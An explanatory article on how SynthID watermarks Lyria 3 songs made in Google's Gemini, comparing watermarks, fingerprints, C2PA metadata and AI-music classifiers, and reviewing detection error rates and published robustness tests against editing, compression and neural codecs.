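# How Lyria 3 songs made in Gemini are marked and detected as AI-generated

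## What Google announced, and four ways to identify an AI-generated song

Lyria 3 is a music generation model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division. It turns a short description into a finished recording, with lyrics and singing if the user wants them. Google released it in beta in the app for its Gemini chatbot on 18 February 2026. *A new way to express yourself* (Yawili and Hamed Torres, 2026), the launch post, described 30-second tracks that Gemini makes from text, photos or video. The feature was open to users aged 18 or over and worked in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese, first on desktop and then on phones over the following days. Google also opened it to customers of Workspace, its office software, and *Create custom soundtracks with Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* (2026) suggested turning a welcome email for a new colleague into a song.

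Google said the tracks were meant for having fun and sharing, not as masterpieces. But users can download a Gemini song as an ordinary audio file, and people who hear it later may not know where it came from.

Google announced three measures to address this and the related worry about copying. It puts SynthID, Google DeepMind's hidden watermark for AI-generated images, video, audio and text, into every track that Gemini generates. It also extended Gemini's existing image and video checks to audio, so users can upload a file and ask whether Google AI made it. Gemini looks for SynthID and also uses its own reasoning to answer. The third measure limits imitation. If a prompt names an artist, Gemini treats the name as broad inspiration for a style or mood. Filters compare the results with existing content, and people can report a track they think violates their rights. Yawili and Hamed Torres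 conceded that this last approach "might not be foolproof".

### Four methods and one imaginary song

There are three common ways besides watermarking to find out where a song came from, and each method fails in different situations. To see how, suppose Nadia asks Gemini for a sea shanty about a broken dishwasher. She downloads it and sends it to her brother Tom, who uploads it to a streaming service under his band's name. An employee of the service has doubts about it.

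A *watermark* is a hidden signal in the sound itself, which matching software can find. Google has to add it before Nadia receives her file, by changing the sound in ways too slight to hear. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, describes a mark that a matching detector should still recover after someone has cropped or compressed the file. For audio, Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023) adds noise and changes of speed to the list of things the mark should withstand. If Tom splices the shanty into a longer track, the detector can in principle still show which part came from Lyria. (Some watermarks also carry a payload, a message in bits that might identify, say, the account that made the song. Others only signal that they are present.)

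The employee cannot hear the mark and needs Google's detector to find it. She can ask Gemini or use the standalone platform that Kohli (2026) announced on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. She also has to think to check. The marketing trade site PPC Land notes that a system receiving an exported Lyria track can identify it only if that system checks for SynthID. Tom's best hope of defeating the mark is a process that discards small hidden signals, as a neural codec, a compression system that rebuilds audio with a neural network, may do. If Nadia had used a generator that never adds SynthID, the song would have had no SynthID mark to detect. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a human made the song.

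A *fingerprint* is a compact description that software computes from a recording, without changing the sound, and matches against a database. One common design notes the strongest frequencies at each moment and the spacing between them. Phone apps that name the song playing in a café work in roughly this way. For a search to find the shanty, Google would have to compute and store its fingerprint when the song was generated, then either share the database or run searches for other people. If Google did this, Tom would need to change the recording quite heavily, for instance in pitch or tempo, to prevent a match. Each track would also need its own entry in the database. Google warns developers in *Generate music with Lyria 3.5* that the same prompt can give different results each time, so the fingerprint of Nadia's first shanty would not find her second.

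*Content Credentials* are signed metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside the sound, like the title and the artist's name. They use an industry standard called C2PA to record how someone made and edited the file. Richardson (2024), in *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*, presented Google's work on the standard as part of an effort to show people the history of what they see online. When it generates a file, the company writes a record naming its tool, computes a short digest of the audio, and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with software that reads the standard can then check the signature without a secret detector. Gemini can check it on the web and on Android phones, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. OpenAI also has a checker that looks for C2PA metadata, according to a guide from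 the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters.

The record can be lost because it is stored in the file rather than in the sound. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* draws the same contrast, between a mark inside the audio waveform and metadata attached to the content. Tom can remove the record by converting the shanty with a program that drops metadata, or by playing the song through a loudspeaker and recording that. If he edits the sound but leaves the old record in place, the digest no longer matches and the check fails, which at least shows the employee that something changed. The shanty may never have had a record, because in the February announcement Google promised only SynthID for Gemini songs.

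The last method is the *AI-music classifier*, a program that judges from the sound alone whether AI generated a track. Its developers train it on large numbers of human and generated recordings until it can tell them apart. Anyone who has the program can run it without Google's cooperation, and nothing has to be done to the song when it is generated. This makes it the obvious tool for songs from generators that leave no mark, and probably the first one the employee would try if uploads come from many sources. But it returns an estimate, while the other methods look for something definite. A new music model may leave traces unlike those in the training examples, and Tom may be able to obscure the traces by adding noise and effects. The classifier can also mistake a heavily processed human recording for a generated one.

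Tom's band could get around all of these methods by learning the shanty and playing it in a studio, even though Lyria wrote the tune and the words. The new recording would have no watermark and no record from Google, its sound would come from people, and a fingerprint of the original would probably miss it.

### True and false positives

A detector's *true positive rate* is the share of marked (or AI-generated) files that it correctly flags. Its *false positive rate* is the share of unmarked (or human-made) files that it wrongly flags. Judging a detector requires both rates, since a program that flags every file has a true positive rate of 100%. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a file is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more generated songs but also wrongly flags more human-made ones.

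A detector's true positive rate also depends on which files testers count. For a watermark detector, they count only marked files. A SynthID detector that found 99 of every 100 marked songs would have a rate of 99%, even if it missed every song from generators that don't use SynthID. A classifier's rate similarly depends on which generators the testers chose.

Even when a classifier's true and false positive rates are known, how far to trust its flags depends on what share of the songs it checks are AI-generated. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% (both numbers are invented). The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* reports that the streaming service Deezer receives around 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of its new uploads. If humans made another 80,000 of each day's uploads, the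 classifier would flag 81,000 generated tracks and 800 human ones, so about 99% of its flags would be right. If a radio station used the same classifier on an archive of 10,000 recordings, 20 of them generated, the classifier would flag 18 of those 20 and about 100 human recordings, so roughly 85% of its flags would be wrong.

Google did not release figures of this kind with Lyria 3. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026) is the model card, the developer's summary of how the model works and its known limits. It lists SynthID among the safety measures but gives neither rate, so outside readers cannot tell from it how reliable a positive or negative detection result is.

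### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether the shanty is "AI" may want to know whether AI made it, whether this particular company's AI made it, or whether it copies someone. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

A classifier tries to determine whether any AI made the song, while the check that Google announced in February looks only for Google AI. If Gemini finds no mark in Tom's upload, the song could still have come from a generator that does not use SynthID. SynthID can detect only the use of AI that adds its mark, although Google DeepMind's product page, *Lyria 3*, describes it more broadly as a way to detect "whether music has been created or edited using AI".

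Since then, a positive result has also become less specific to Google. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as SynthID partners, and ElevenLabs sells AI music. On its page *Google SynthID*, Google DeepMind offers the public detector for files made with AI from Google or its partners. As of late 2026, a SynthID hit is therefore good evidence that AI made or edited at least part of a file, but weaker evidence that the AI was Google's, unless the tool also names the company.

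Whether a song copies an artist is a separate question from whether AI made it. In 2023, Google tested Dream Track, an experiment that let a small group of YouTube creators generate soundtracks in the voices of nine artists who had agreed to take part, including Charlie Puth, Sia and T-Pain. These songs deliberately imitated particular singers, and Google had promised to watermark them as AI-generated. Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3* describes the new model's focus as original vocals and instrumentals, but the watermark would be the same if a song closely imitated an artist.

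An *output filter* checks whether the shanty copies an existing song by comparing it with existing songs before the user receives the track. Fingerprints can help if the database holds released recordings instead of generated ones, although they are better at detecting a reused recording than a copied melody or a familiar voice. Yawili and Hamed Torres do not explain how Google's filters make the comparison.

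### The releases, and the promise that came with each

Google has released several versions of Lyria, and its wording about the watermark has shifted a little along the way.

- **16 November 2023.** Google DeepMind announced the first Lyria model together with Dream Track. It promised SynthID on any content that the model published.
- **18 February 2026.** Lyria 3 arrived in Gemini. The promise covered all tracks generated in the app.
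- **March 2026.** With *Lyria 3 Pro*, Google raised the maximum length to three minutes, for paying Gemini subscribers first. It also brought its music models to more products, including Google Vids, a video editor, and Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. It promised SynthID on all outputs of both Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro.
- **29 July 2026.** Google (2026) released Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music, its music-making tool, with a short post that did not mention a watermark.
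- **4 September 2026.** In *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026), Google brought the newer model to the Gemini app and to outside developers. This post did not mention a watermark either.

The change of scope in March matters because it extended Google's promise from songs made in the Gemini app to every output of the model, including songs from other companies' products that run on Lyria.

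Google probably did not retreat from its February watermarking promise with Lyria 3.5, although its two posts about the model give that impression. Its developer documentation for Lyria 3.5 says that all generated audio includes a SynthID watermark, and in late November 2026 Google still made the February promise for all tracks from the Gemini app on its product page, *Lyria 3.5*. The commitment therefore carried over for Gemini and for developers who use the model directly, but it is less certain for Flow Music. The model card applies to Lyria 3 "and subsequent versions" and lists SynthID among the measures for them, and The Next Web reported in September that every Lyria track carries the mark. Neither is quite a promise from Google about songs made in Flow Music, though there is no sign that Google left the watermark out of them.

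## How the SynthID watermark is put into a song and read back

Google has published only an outline of how SynthID marks music, which dates from the launch of the first Lyria model in November 2023. Software turns the finished track into a spectrogram, adds the watermark to it, and turns the result back into sound. Google DeepMind has published a far more detailed paper on its image watermark. Any account of what probably happens to Nadia's shanty has to combine the outline with that paper and with other researchers' work on audio.

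### From sound to spectrogram and back

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, called samples, that trace the movement of a loudspeaker. At 44.1 kHz, a common rate for music, each second has 44,100 samples. This list, the waveform, shows when a song is loud but little about which notes are sounding, because the sounds of the singer, the accordion and the drum are added into a single number at each instant.

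A *spectrogram* separates sound by frequency. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping slices and measures each slice's energy at each frequency. The result is a grid, with time running across and frequency running up, in which each cell holds the strength of a narrow band of frequencies at one moment. If the slices are 2,048 samples long, a common choice, each lasts 46 milliseconds and each band is about 22 Hz wide. A held note appears as a horizontal line, with more lines above it for the overtones, and a drum hit appears as a vertical line.

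SynthID adds its watermark to this grid, according to Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, a product page written after the 2023 launch. The software then has to turn the grid back into a playable waveform. Besides the strengths in the grid, this requires the wave's phase, meaning how far each frequency is through its cycle in each slice. A converter can keep the original track's phase or estimate a new one, and Google DeepMind did not explain which SynthID does. It did say that the conversion uses "audio properties" to keep the mark inaudible.

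The page also described two deep learning models, one that adds the watermark and one that identifies it. The developers tuned them to align the watermark with the content it goes into.

Parts of the method were already familiar when Google DeepMind's launch post called it "unlike anything that exists today". *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, cites papers from 1996 on hiding data in faint echoes and on spread-spectrum marks, which spread a weak signal over many frequencies. In those methods, engineers chose which features of the sound to change. More recent methods train neural networks on large amounts of audio to learn where to put a mark and how to recover it.

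### Why listeners don't hear the mark

*Auditory masking* is the effect by which a loud sound stops people from noticing a quieter one close to it in frequency or time. For example, someone next to a running dishwasher may not notice the hum of the fridge. The hum still reaches the ear, but nearby frequencies move overlapping parts of a membrane in the inner ear, so the quiet sound adds little to the movement the loud one already causes. A microphone would still record the hum, and software that analyzes the recording does not have the ear's limitation.

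A watermark designer can therefore put more of the mark under a loud accordion chord, at frequencies near those of the chord, and less of it in the pause before the chorus. *LambdaMark* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common practice in modern audio watermarking to place the changes in cells of the grid where the original sound is already strong. Google DeepMind's phrase "audio properties" presumably refers to masking too. ElevenLabs, a SynthID customer, is more explicit and tells users in *Can I hear the SynthID watermark* that the pattern sits at frequencies that the existing audio masks.

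MP3 encoders also use masking to decide which sounds to discard, so a mark must be too weak for a listener to notice but strong enough to survive compression. Serra and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between how much information a mark carries, how audible it is, and how well it survives. Adding energy helps a mark survive but makes it easier to hear. They think sound quality comes first in consumer music, while someone tracing leaked recordings might accept slight distortion. Li and colleagues add that masking makes the mark's location somewhat predictable, which helps anyone who wants to remove it.

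### How software can find a signal that people can't hear

The following example is simplified and is not SynthID's algorithm. It works directly on the waveform, with no spectrogram, masking or neural network. It shows how a detector can find a very faint signal without the unmarked song to compare against, and why the length of the clip matters so much.

Suppose a company keeps a secret list of +1s and −1s, as random as coin flips, with one entry for each sample of the song. To mark the song, it multiplies each entry by 1% of the music's typical amplitude, σ (the standard deviation of the samples), and adds the result to the matching sample. This makes the added pattern 40 decibels quieter than the music.

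To check a clip, the detector multiplies each sample by the matching entry in the list and adds up the products. This is a correlation. In an unmarked clip, the random signs make the products cancel, though not perfectly. For *n* samples, the leftover total is typically about σ√*n*, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. In a marked clip the pattern also meets itself. Plus times plus and minus times minus both give plus, so each sample contributes an extra 0.01σ, and the whole clip contributes 0.01σ*n*. Dividing this by the size of the leftovers gives the average score of a marked clip:

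z = 0.01σ*n* ÷ σ√*n* = 0.01 × √*n*

The scores of marked clips vary around this average and those of unmarked clips vary around zero, both with a standard deviation of 1. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold has to be 3.09, because only one unmarked clip in a thousand scores higher than that.

| Length of clip | Samples | Average score if marked | Share of marked clips caught |
|---|---|---|---|
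| 1 second | 44,100 | 2.1 | about 16% |
| 10 seconds | 441,000 | 6.6 | more than 99.9% |
| 30 seconds | 1,323,000 | 11.5 | practically all |

A one-second clip has an average score below the threshold, so the detector catches it only when chance raises the score by about one point. At 2.2 seconds, it catches half of the clips. Detection improves quickly with clip length because the hidden signal grows in proportion to *n*, while the leftovers grow only in proportion to √*n*. For the same reason, a mark at half the amplitude needs a clip four times as long to reach the same score.

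A longer message is harder to read back because each bit gets less of the song. Google could divide a thirty-second song into equal stretches, one for each bit, and add the pattern for a 1 or the reversed pattern for a 0. With a 16-bit message, the detector would read the whole message correctly about 97% of the time. With 136 bits, each stretch would last only 0.22 seconds, and the detector would get about 84% of the individual bits right but almost never recover the complete message.

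This toy scheme fails if Tom trims even one sample from the start of the song, because every entry in the list is then compared with the wrong sample and the score drops to around zero. The detector could try many alignments, but each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. A thousand independent attempts at a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 63% of unmarked clips, so the threshold would have to be raised, which would make short marked clips harder to detect.

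Using one pattern for every song is also risky. Someone who averaged 10,000 marked songs, sample by sample, would cancel most of the music and could guess about 84% of the signs in the secret list. Subtracting the guessed pattern from a marked song would lower its average score by about two thirds, and adding it to a human recording could make that recording look AI-generated. The list has to stay secret because anyone who had it could remove or forge the mark in the same way. *MelShield* (2026), a watermark for synthetic speech, also depends on a secret key, and reading with the wrong key is meant to give much the same result as reading unmarked audio.

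### What Google has documented for images

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) uses two trained neural networks instead of a fixed list. The encoder takes a finished image and returns a slightly altered copy. The decoder takes any image and returns a score for whether it carries the mark, without access to the original or the prompt.

The music watermark's design is likely similar to the image watermark's, since six of the nine people Google DeepMind credited for SynthID's audio version in 2023 are core contributors to the image paper. Gowal and colleagues also write that their conclusions on deployment, constraints and threats carry over to audio, but they don't claim that their networks do.

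The developers train the encoder *f* and the decoder *g* together. In simplified notation, training looks for the pair that minimises the average of

loss(*g*(*t*(*f*(*x*))), marked) + loss(*g*(*t*(*x*)), unmarked), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is an image and *t* is a random change such as compression, cropping or added noise. The first term penalises the encoder and decoder when the decoder misses a mark after the change, and the second penalises them when the decoder reports a mark in an unmarked image. The final condition limits the visible difference *d* between the marked copy and the original to a maximum of ε. The encoder therefore learns to produce marks that survive the changes used in training, so a trained system can avoid the toy scheme's alignment problem. For music, those changes would include MP3 compression and a faster tempo.

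No mathematical measure of visible difference was good enough by itself, so the team relied on people. During development, team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The goal was usually for them to succeed 40% to 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Outside raters looked for flaws in one version at a time, which is closer to what ordinary users experience, since they never see the unmarked version. Google has published no such listening test for SynthID on music.

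The training also ties each mark to its image, because Gowal and colleagues added a term that discourages marks that would still work on a different image. Something similar seems to be true of audio. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, reports that every file gets its own pattern and that nobody can copy the mark onto other audio. If so, averaging thousands of Lyria songs would reveal much less than it does in the toy scheme.

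#### Presence and payload

Some watermarks use the same message to show that a mark is present and to carry information. Their detectors read the bits, compare them with a reference message, and report a watermark if enough bits match. This fails if the correct reference message isn't available. SynthID-Image has a separate score for presence, so it can report that an image carries a mark even if damage has made the message unreadable. The message distinguishes between, for instance, generative models or companies that use the system.

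SynthID-O, the version for outside partners, hides 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Even if a decoder read each bit correctly 99% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all 136 right only about a quarter of the time. Gowal and colleagues suggest redundant coding, which uses some of the bits to protect the others, as one way to deal with this.

#### The threshold and uncertain results

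Gowal and colleagues set the threshold by comparison with real unmarked images, because a neural network's scores don't follow a simple formula like the one that gives the threshold in the toy scheme. Suppose the operator has stored the scores of 9,999 unmarked images, and four of them are at least as high as the score of a new image. The new image's p-value is then (4 + 1) ÷ (9,999 + 1), or 0.0005. If the system flags only images with a p-value of 0.001 or less, its false positive rate will be at most 0.1%. The operator therefore needs at least 999 unmarked examples, because with fewer, no image could get a p-value that low.

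This guarantee depends on the stored examples resembling the files that people will check. If the examples are all studio pop, it might not hold for field recordings or heavily distorted guitar.

The operator can run the same comparison against marked examples to see whether a low score would be surprising for a marked file. A badly damaged image may get a score that would not be unusual for either a marked or an unmarked image. Gowal and colleagues let the system abstain in such cases, which limits both kinds of error but leaves some files undecided. The 2023 product page described three confidence levels for image results but none for audio.

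#### Updating the mark

After a company releases an encoder, it can keep improving the decoder, but it can't change the files it has already marked. This deployment lesson ought to apply to music too. If Google gave Lyria a better watermark next year, its tools would still have to look for the old one in songs from 2026, and each extra version makes a check require more computation and its result harder to interpret.

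### What Google has not published about audio

For audio, Google has confirmed the three spectrogram steps, the two trained models, and the detector's ability to scan different points of a track. It has not published the design of the networks, the spectrogram settings, or the strength of the mark. It also has not disclosed whether a song carries a payload, the length of any payload, the detection threshold, or the detector's error rate.

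Lyria 3 may not use the method from 2023. Google DeepMind warned at the time that the models behind the examples on its page might differ from those in its products. It repeated the three steps in a 2024 version of the page, *SynthID*, but the current version no longer explains how it marks audio.

Independent researchers have not supplied the missing details. Serra and colleagues list SynthID among the trained audio watermarks, but the only paper they cite for it, by Dathathri and others in 2024, is about watermarking text. They also note that the technical details of commercial watermarks are often not public and that there is no shared benchmark for comparing them.

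One indirect clue about the payload comes from ElevenLabs' help page *Audio Detector*, which states that the company's tool detects only watermarks that ElevenLabs embedded. Something must therefore distinguish its watermarks from those of other SynthID users. A payload that identifies the customer would do this, but so would a separately trained version of the networks for each customer.

Google has a good reason to keep the networks private. An attacker who has the decoder can alter a file little by little until its score falls below the threshold, and Gowal and colleagues rely on limited access to make such attacks harder. This is a much weaker reason to withhold error rates. Google DeepMind published detailed rates for its external image watermark while keeping the deployed system closed, and it could presumably do the same for music.

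### Marking a song while generating it

Gowal and colleagues mark images after generation. A song could instead be marked while the model generates it. Google marks text this way. As a chatbot chooses each word or part of a word, SynthID adjusts the probabilities of the candidates, and the resulting pattern of choices is the watermark.

*MusicMark* (Yun, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does something comparable for songs with lyrics. Its generator is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the lyrics and style tags. It does this in a *latent space*, a compressed representation of the music that uses fewer numbers than a waveform. A decoder then turns the finished latent version into sound.

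MusicMark adds a small network, an adapter, to this process. The adapter has two learned codes for every bit of the message, one that stands for 0 and one that stands for 1, and picks the right code for each position. At selected layers of the generator, the lyrics and tags already influence the developing song through a mechanism called cross-attention. The adapter adds a second channel of the same kind for the message. The two combine as

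output = lyrics and style + α × watermark

where training sets α, the strength of the watermark. The mark thus influences the song at each step, while the music is still taking shape. The watermark channel contributes nothing at the beginning of training, so the model starts out making the same songs as before and changes gradually.

Yun and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and train only the adapter and a detector. One part of the training keeps the marked latent close to the latent that the same lyrics, tags and starting noise would have produced without a mark. On its own, this would erase the watermark, so another part rewards the detector for finding the mark and reading the message. Before the songs reach the detector, the training software damages them in ten ways, including MP3 compression, a neural codec and converting the vocals into another singer's voice.

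MusicMark's detector converts a finished song into a spectrogram whose frequency bands are spaced roughly the way people hear pitch. For each short stretch of time, it gives one result for whether a mark is present and another for each bit of the message. SynthID-Image also separates detecting a mark from reading its message, although it embeds the mark very differently.

### What each approach costs

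Marking a work after generation always changes it, and the change has to be imperceptible. Marking also takes extra computing. Gowal and colleagues aim to add less than 10% to generation time, and they note that audio software can do most of the marking while the generator is still working, which is not possible for images. Fletcher reports that SynthID adds no delay before the first sound.

Yun and colleagues also object that a neural codec can discard a mark that isn't part of the music itself, and that someone can leave out the marking because it is a separate step.

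The first objection is serious for any mark that relies on being inaudible. The second matters more for models that people run on their own computers than for a service like Gemini, where Nadia receives her song from Google's servers and can't skip the watermarking step. MusicMark doesn't obviously solve the problem for local models, because its adapter is added to a generator that works without it. A user with access to the code could switch the adapter off too.

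The main drawback of marking during generation is that the watermark is tied to one model. MusicMark's adapter attaches to particular layers of a particular generator, so a company that replaced the generator would probably have to train a new adapter, and then either run several detectors or train one that recognises all the marks. MusicMark also can't mark existing recordings. Gowal and colleagues warn that some methods that mark during generation make a model's results less varied, which is very difficult to test for. Other methods make detection slow because the detector has to run the diffusion process backwards. MusicMark avoids this by using a trained detector.

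Gowal and colleagues say they chose their approach for images mainly because a single watermark can work on the output of all of Google's models, which is a considerable advantage for a company with so many.

There are also methods in between. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), the message determines a small shift in a neural codec's latent space (its internal description of the sound), and the codec's ordinary decoder turns the shifted version into audio. Developers don't have to retrain the codec or run a separate search for each song. Li and colleagues use a similar shift for speech and make it larger when the latent signal is stronger, much as masking allows a stronger mark under louder music. These methods don't change the generator, but a finished recording has to pass through the encoder and decoder to receive the mark, which may itself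 affect the quality.

Lyria 3 is a latent diffusion model like the one in MusicMark, so it could in principle use any of these approaches. But in the model card, Google DeepMind lists SynthID and safety filtering as "product-level" measures, separate from those it took in training. This and the 2023 outline suggest that Google still adds the mark to finished audio, although it has not confirmed this for Lyria 3.

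## How well the watermark survives editing and compression

Tom will probably change the shanty before he uploads it. He may trim the introduction, speed the song up a little or talk over it, and the streaming service will probably compress the file. Google DeepMind (2023) listed added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed among the edits that the audio watermark should survive, but did not say how much noise or how large a change of speed. On its current help page, Google says more cautiously that the watermark will "usually" survive compression and other alterations, but that the detector may miss it after many of them.

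Google's sample code for developers saves Lyria clips as MP3 files, so the watermark presumably has to survive one round of compression before anyone edits the song.

No one appears to have published a detection rate for SynthID on Lyria tracks, edited or unedited. Google DeepMind gives none in the model card, and independent researchers have mostly tested watermarks they can run themselves. The closest evidence is Google DeepMind's test of its image watermark and other groups' tests of other audio watermarks.

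### The test of SynthID on images

Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs with SynthID-O, the partner version of the image watermark. They then altered the photographs in 30 ways that a phone or social media app might, including crops, rotations, color filters, compression, and overlaid text. They tested seven other watermarks the same way and set each detector's threshold for an average false positive rate of 0.1% with the changes at their most severe.

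When the strength of each change was random, SynthID-O's detector found 99.98% of the marked images, compared with 90.62% for WAM, the next best watermark. With every change at its most severe, the rates were 99.72% for SynthID-O and 83.37% for WAM. Combinations of severe changes were the hardest category, with rates of 98.06% for SynthID-O and 55.96% for WAM.

These are very good results, although Google DeepMind chose the changes and had trained SynthID to withstand many changes of this kind. They are weak evidence about music, because songs are altered in different ways from images. Rotation doesn't apply to a song, and an image test can't include speeding a song up or re-recording it in an echoing kitchen. The audio watermark also uses its own neural networks, which Google DeepMind hasn't published. The image test is evidence that Google DeepMind knows how to build a robust watermark,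 but we can't use it to estimate how well the shanty's watermark would survive.

### Tests of other audio watermarks

In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (2025), Özer, Choi and colleagues at Sony tested how well four published watermarks (AudioSeal, SilentCipher, Timbre and WavMark) survived 20 kinds of change to music, speech and environmental sounds. Five expert listeners helped them separate changes that people can barely hear from changes that are audible but still acceptable. They mainly measured how often software recovered the complete hidden message, which is harder than detecting that a mark is present. For music with audible changes, the average recovery rate ranged from 49% for SilentCipher to 78% for Timbre.

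Yun and colleagues also tested whether detectors could tell marked songs from unmarked ones. They generated about 2,000 songs and compared MusicMark, their method of marking a song during generation, with watermarks added afterwards. One of these was AudioSeal-M, a version of AudioSeal that they retrained on the same music and edits as MusicMark. They applied each of 18 general edits to about 111 songs, and two further edits, which replaced the singer's voice, to all of the songs. The table gives the share of files that each detector classified correctly; half of the files were marked.

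| Change to the song | WavMark | AudioSeal | AudioSeal-M | MusicMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 99.1% | 92.4% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Added random noise | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated room echo | 100% | 92.0% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Only a random half kept | 100% | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |
| New tempo, same pitch | 100% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 100% |
| New speed and pitch | 52.3% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
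| Different singing voice | 99.5% | 93.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| EnCodec (neural codec) | 50.5% | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| DAC (neural codec) | 50.5% | 99.6% | 57.2% | 100% |
| SNAC (neural codec) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 100% |

Random guessing would score 50%. A detector that never flags an unmarked song would also score 50% if it found none of the marked ones. If AudioSeal never flagged an unmarked song, its 87% score for half-length songs means that it found about 74% of the marked ones.

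MusicMark's near-perfect scores call for some caution because Yun and colleagues tested their own system on small groups of songs. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-made songs would have about a one-in-three chance of flagging none in a group of 111, so the test can't establish a false positive rate as low as the 0.1% in the image study.

### Compression, noise and speech over the music

MP3 compression weakens a watermark by discarding much of the sound that listeners can't hear over louder sounds. But it keeps the song's timing and the main features of its spectrogram, so what remains of the watermark's pattern is still where the detector checks for it.

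After editing or compression, it is easier to detect a watermark than to recover its complete message. In Yun and colleagues' test, AudioSeal's detector classified 92% of files correctly after MP3 compression but never recovered a complete message. Results also depend heavily on the details of the test, so a general claim that a watermark survives MP3 compression means little without the settings. WavMark's complete message survived MP3 compression in 91% of Yun and colleagues' songs, but in only about 30% of the recordings that Özer and colleagues used.

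Faint noise is mostly harmless because it is unrelated to the hidden pattern and largely cancels out over a long clip. Speech is also unrelated to the pattern, but it can be far louder than the song. Suppose a podcaster plays 30 seconds of the shanty under a voice with four times the music's amplitude. In the toy scheme from the previous section, the voice would make the random leftovers about four times larger without strengthening the pattern. The average score would fall from 11.5 to 2.8, and the detector would catch only 38% of such clips. With a minute of music, it would catch 80%. A real detector might do better by using the pauses between sentences.

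The published tests don't settle how well the watermark survives a presenter talking over a song. Özer and colleagues mixed in background noise that was always at least 20 decibels quieter than the recording, far quieter than a presenter's voice would be. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes this problem for AI-music classifiers. Those trained on clean audio do worse on broadcasts, where the music is short and partly covered by speech.

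### Trimming, speed and pitch

Trimming doesn't change the remaining sound, but it moves the starting point and leaves the detector less audio to analyze. This breaks the toy scheme, but trained detectors usually still work. After Yun and colleagues removed half of each song, three of the four detectors in the table made no mistakes. However, AudioSeal-M's detector never recovered the complete message from the shortened songs. Detecting the watermark without its full message would be enough for a streaming service that wants to label AI-generated music, but not for tracing the account that made a song.

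Trimming is a bigger problem for marks that depend on how a model divides up sound. In *Hidden in Plain Tokens*, Milis, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied models that build audio from a sequence of tokens, which are short coded units. Their watermark makes the model favor certain tokens, and a detector converts the sound back into tokens and counts the favored ones. Cutting the recording in the middle of a unit shifts all the later boundaries and changes many of the tokens.

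Milis and colleagues report the strength of the evidence on a logarithmic scale, on which 2 corresponds to a false positive rate of 1%. For conversational speech with a standard mark of this type, the average fell from 8.5 to 7.5 after MP3 compression, but cropping reduced it to 1.5. Their improved version, which groups tokens that the conversion often confuses, scored 42.5 before editing and 16.5 after cropping. They still describe cropping and speed changes as its main weakness, and note that people routinely make both edits in short social media clips.

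Changing a song's speed moves its whole spectrogram. If Tom plays the shanty 6% faster, everything happens sooner and the pitch rises by about a semitone. A pattern at 1,000 Hz moves to 1,060 Hz, nearly three rows up in a grid with 22 Hz bands. Some software instead changes the tempo while keeping the pitch. A watermark can survive one of these edits and fail the other. WavMark's detector coped with a change of tempo alone but did little better than guessing when the pitch changed too, while AudioSeal-M's did the opposite. AudioSeal-M's training had included changes of speed but not of tempo alone, which probably explains its result. MusicMark had the same training but survived both.

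This makes it risky to read Google's claim more broadly than it is worded. In 2023, Google DeepMind mentioned speeding up and slowing down, but not changing the pitch while keeping the tempo. None of these research teams tested that edit.

### Playing the song through a loudspeaker

Tom could also play the shanty in his kitchen and record it on his phone. The loudspeaker weakens some frequencies, the room adds echoes and noise, and the phone probably compresses the result. The clocks in the two devices also differ slightly. A difference of 50 parts per million would put the recording 66 samples out of step after 30 seconds. That would defeat the toy scheme but should barely affect a trained detector.

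Özer et al. and Yun et al. simulated room echo with software, and the detectors in the table still classified at least 92% of files correctly. Complete messages survived less often. With audible echo, the share that Özer et al. recovered ranged from 22% for AudioSeal to 73% for WavMark.

A real kitchen recording would probably be a harder test because it changes the audio in several ways at once. Combined changes were also the hardest category for SynthID-Image, and Google's warning is about files with many alterations.

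### Rebuilding by a neural codec

Neural codecs damage most watermarks far more than MP3 compression does. Developers train these codecs to preserve what people hear, so they can discard a watermark designed to be inaudible.

Özer and colleagues recovered almost no complete messages from any of the four watermarks after compression with the neural codec DAC. They retrained AudioSeal and SilentCipher with neural codecs among the training edits, but still recovered no complete messages after DAC. Yun and colleagues found that the original AudioSeal remained detectable after DAC, but the retrained AudioSeal-M mostly did not. They detected MusicMark in every song after DAC and after SNAC, although it had been trained on neither. Its complete message survived in only 34% of songs after DAC and 26% after SNAC.

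*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* points out that neural codecs are a basic component of today's audio generators. So if Nadia asked another AI tool to extend her shanty, she might remove the watermark without meaning to.

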